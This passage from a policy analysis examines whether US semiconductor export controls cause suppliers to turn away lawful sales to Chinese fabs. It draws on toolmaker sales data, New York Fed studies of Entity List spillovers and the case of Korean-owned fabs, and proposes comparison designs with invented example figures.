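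The tripling also depends partly on which companies count as restricted. Suppose ASML sells $500 million of machines a year to a Chinese chipmaker, and the US adds the chipmaker to the Entity List at the end of 2022. ASML's sales to restricted companies would rise by $500 million the next year, even if it sold no more machines than before. The US added YMTC to the list that December, so some of the increase probably comes from this reclassification.

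Early figures for 2025 in the committee's report suggest that restricted companies were buying less from ASML and Tokyo Electron, which the US rules of December 2024 largely exempt. McGuire cited the report as evidence that those rules were working, but wrongly described the slowdown as one among American toolmakers. The two foreign toolmakers may have become more cautious, or their customers may already have had enough machines.

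### Removing American parts

A foreign toolmaker can avoid some US controls by replacing American components. McGuire pointed out that companies often design machines to accept competing parts from several suppliers, and that Japan and the United States are the two largest sources of these parts. Replacing an American valve or power supply may therefore be fairly easy. However, some specialised components in ASML's and Tokyo Electron's advanced machines come only from American firms.

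A toolmaker's incentive to remove US parts depends on which country it is in. A Dutch or Japanese company can often take its machine outside US jurisdiction by removing them, but a Korean company gains less because the December 2024 rules may still cover its machine. McGuire considered it effectively impossible to remove US technology from the whole chip supply chain.

Sales of finished machines to China would not reveal this kind of loss. If a Japanese toolmaker stopped buying an American firm's valves, it could still sell the same number of machines to the same fabs, and the loss would appear in the American firm's sales to Japan. If the toolmaker redesigned the machine for all its customers, the American firm would also lose sales of valves for machines going to other countries.

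### Did suppliers drop customers that were not on a list?

Economists have found that American firms lost customers the government had not targeted. In *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a 2024 New York Fed paper revised in 2025, Crosignani, Han and colleagues studied what happened to US suppliers after BIS put one of their Chinese customers on a list.

The study collected the names of 732 Chinese companies, universities and institutes from the Entity List, the military end-user list and the Unverified List, which covers parties whose legitimacy BIS could not confirm. A search for these names in a commercial database of suppliers and customers found 92 listed Chinese companies with 358 suppliers, 176 of which were supplying them around the time they were listed. The supply data ran to the third quarter of 2023.

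The study compared these suppliers with other firms that sold to China but had no listed customers. It matched firms by industry and size and followed them from three years before a listing to three years after. The comparison helps rule out causes that affected both groups, such as the 2018 and 2019 tariffs. The two groups had been ending relationships at similar rates before the listings, which makes it more likely that the listings caused the later difference.

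After a listing, the affected suppliers ended 50 to 75 percent more relationships with untargeted Chinese customers than comparable firms did. This does not mean they dropped 50 to 75 percent of those customers. They also formed 60 to 68 percent fewer new relationships in China. If comparable firms ended four relationships and started ten, for example, the affected firms would end six or seven and start three or four.

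Crosignani and colleagues suggested that suppliers feared their other customers would pass goods to the listed company, or that the government would list those customers next. Either fear could lead to over-compliance. But the database records only that a relationship ended, not who ended it or why. A Chinese customer might have left first because it no longer trusted American suppliers. Some suppliers may also have had good reason to think that an unlisted customer was buying for a listed one, in which case the law required them to stop selling to it.

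The database relies on public sources such as company filings, websites and press releases. After a listing, a supplier may keep selling to its Chinese customers but stop mentioning them in public. The database would then count those relationships as lost, so the true effect could be smaller than the estimate.

The study also shows that the suppliers' share prices fell by 2.5 percent more than expected in the 20 days after a listing, an average loss of $857 million in market value per supplier and about $130 billion in total. Their revenue fell by 8.6 percent and their employment by 6.6 percent, relative to similar firms. They did not significantly cut investment. In the three years after a listing, they did not replace the lost customers with new ones in the United States or in allied countries.

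Two toolmakers' chief executives had expected an easier adjustment. The House Select Committee on the CCP quoted Peter Wennink, then head of ASML, and Rick Wallace of KLA as saying that customers who didn't build fabs in China would build them elsewhere. Over a decade, that may be right for a company with few competitors. But the New York Fed paper covers many kinds of supplier over three years, and a smaller firm may not get the order when the fab moves.

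The Chinese companies adjusted faster. Listed companies ended more relationships with US suppliers and formed new ones with Chinese suppliers, so their total number of suppliers hardly changed. Non-US firms that already supplied them earned more revenue, especially firms from countries allied with the United States. This is better evidence of switching than the toolmakers' totals, because it comes from a comparison of listed and unlisted companies.

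These results may not fully apply to chip factories. The study covers named companies, many of them in telecommunications and transport, and its data end a year after the fab control began. Suppliers lost other Chinese customers even though a listing told them exactly whom to avoid, so a rule that names nobody might make them more cautious. But the effect could also be weaker, because a listing is dramatic news about one particular customer, whereas a supplier may hardly notice a general rule.

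*Navigating Geoeconomic Risk*, a later paper by Crosignani, Han and Macchiavelli first published in November 2025, found that mutual funds holding shares in affected suppliers had lower and more volatile returns, and that their managers responded by selling shares in exporters to China. If investors generally avoid such exporters, a company has a reason to reduce its Chinese business even when its lawyers are confident that every sale is legal.

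### The Korean-owned fabs

For Samsung's and SK Hynix's fabs in China, the uncertainty since the move to annual licences in 2026 has been about whether and when the US government will let equipment in. A public list would add little, because it is already well known who owns these fabs and roughly what they make.

The United States may have lost a large investment because of the delay. On 4 December 2026, Reuters reported that Solidigm, SK Hynix's American storage business, had dropped a plan to spend $45 billion on two NAND fabs in New York State. According to 권's account of the report, Solidigm had intended to pay for the fabs by expanding production in Dalian, and gave up when US approval for the Dalian equipment was late. Solidigm said only that it was considering various options and had not decided anything specific.

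If the report is right, a control on supplies to China prevented construction in the United States, though licensing was probably not the only reason. 권 also described high production costs, doubts about the electricity supply and uncertainty over subsidies, any of which could weaken the case for a $45 billion project. The Korean companies are still investing in the United States. Samsung is building a fab in Texas, and SK Hynix broke ground on a packaging plant in Indiana in August.

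Leaving China would be difficult too. An industry expert told 권 that a company would struggle to get a fair price for its Chinese operations while US rules limit them. SK Hynix has denied that it plans to sell its stake in a packaging business in Chongqing.

Tighter controls could also help the Korean companies. *삼성·SK, 美 매치법에 中공장 부담···CXMT·YMTC 추격은 제동* (고, 2026) reported that the MATCH Act might make it harder for them to upgrade their Chinese fabs but slow their Chinese rivals, CXMT and YMTC. A Korean company could therefore lose output in Wuxi or Xi'an and still earn more from its memory chips elsewhere.

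### Why sales totals can't settle the question

The growth in tool sales to China does not disprove over-compliance. In a hypothetical case, American firms sold $100 million of pumps to Chinese fabs in 2022 and $140 million in 2024, but the fabs wanted to buy $180 million in 2024. Sales grew by 40 percent, but were still $40 million below demand. The sales total doesn't show how much of that $40 million the law prohibited.

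The largest companies also dominate the totals. If 200 small suppliers each turned away $500,000 of lawful orders, together they would lose $100 million in sales. That is about a quarter of one percent of the five toolmakers' China sales in 2024, so a small error in the toolmakers' figures could hide the loss.

Lost sales don't prove over-compliance either. In the example, BIS might have refused licences for $20 million of the pumps, and Japanese competitors might have won another $15 million on price. Only the remaining $5 million would be lawful business that suppliers declined out of caution. A company that reports a $40 million loss "due to export controls" may not know how much of the loss came from each cause, and if it is lobbying for looser rules, it has little reason to find out.

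### A comparison that could isolate uncertainty

Comparing trade with a fab before and after BIS names it does not isolate the effect of uncertainty. A listing changes the law, so sales should fall even if no supplier had any doubts. BIS also tends to notice fabs that are expanding quickly, and such a fab may buy most of its machines shortly before the listing and need fewer afterwards in any case.

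A more informative test would be to track sales of ordinary EAR99 goods to a fab that BIS had publicly confirmed made only older chips. A supplier that saw no warning signs could already ship these goods without a licence, so the confirmation would remove doubt without changing what the law allowed. If sales then rose, suppliers had probably been holding back. Sales of 3B991 parts would be less useful, because the confirmation would also free suppliers from a licence requirement.

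A researcher would need comparison groups as well. The figures below are invented.

| EAR99-type goods sold to | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed fabs, by US firms | $10 million | $14 million | +$4 million |
| Similar unconfirmed fabs, by US firms | $10 million | $11 million | +$1 million |
| Confirmed fabs, by Japanese firms | $10 million | $11 million | +$1 million |
| Similar unconfirmed fabs, by Japanese firms | $10 million | $11 million | +$1 million |

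American sales grew by $3 million more at the confirmed fabs than at the others, while Japanese sales grew equally at both. Uncertainty had therefore probably been preventing that extra $3 million in trade. If Japanese sales had also grown by $4 million at the confirmed fabs, a better explanation would be that those fabs were expanding.

Without such confirmations, researchers could study past events, such as HHGrace's loss of validated status in December 2024. If its fabs make only older chips, suppliers could still lawfully send them EAR99 goods, and a sudden drop in those sales would suggest that suppliers were being cautious. That evidence would not be conclusive, since a supplier might reasonably have treated the loss of status as a warning sign.

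The 50 percent ownership rule offers another test. A company in which listed parties hold 30 percent was never covered, so its orders should not have changed when the rule began in September 2025 or when BIS suspended it six weeks later. If American firms stopped supplying such companies in October and resumed in November, they were probably avoiding lawful sales. Six weeks is too short to see much change in machine deliveries, but it might be long enough to see one in deliveries of chemicals and spare parts.

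Much of the necessary data exists. American exporters file electronic declarations that give each shipment's value, classification and recipient, and the government could let researchers match these to particular fabs. The records would still leave out goods that pass through a foreign toolmaker or an unidentified distributor, and many EAR99 shipments worth $2,500 or less, which generally need no declaration. Over-compliance is likely to be most common in small orders, and to measure it there, researchers would have to ask suppliers which orders and requests for quotes they turned down.
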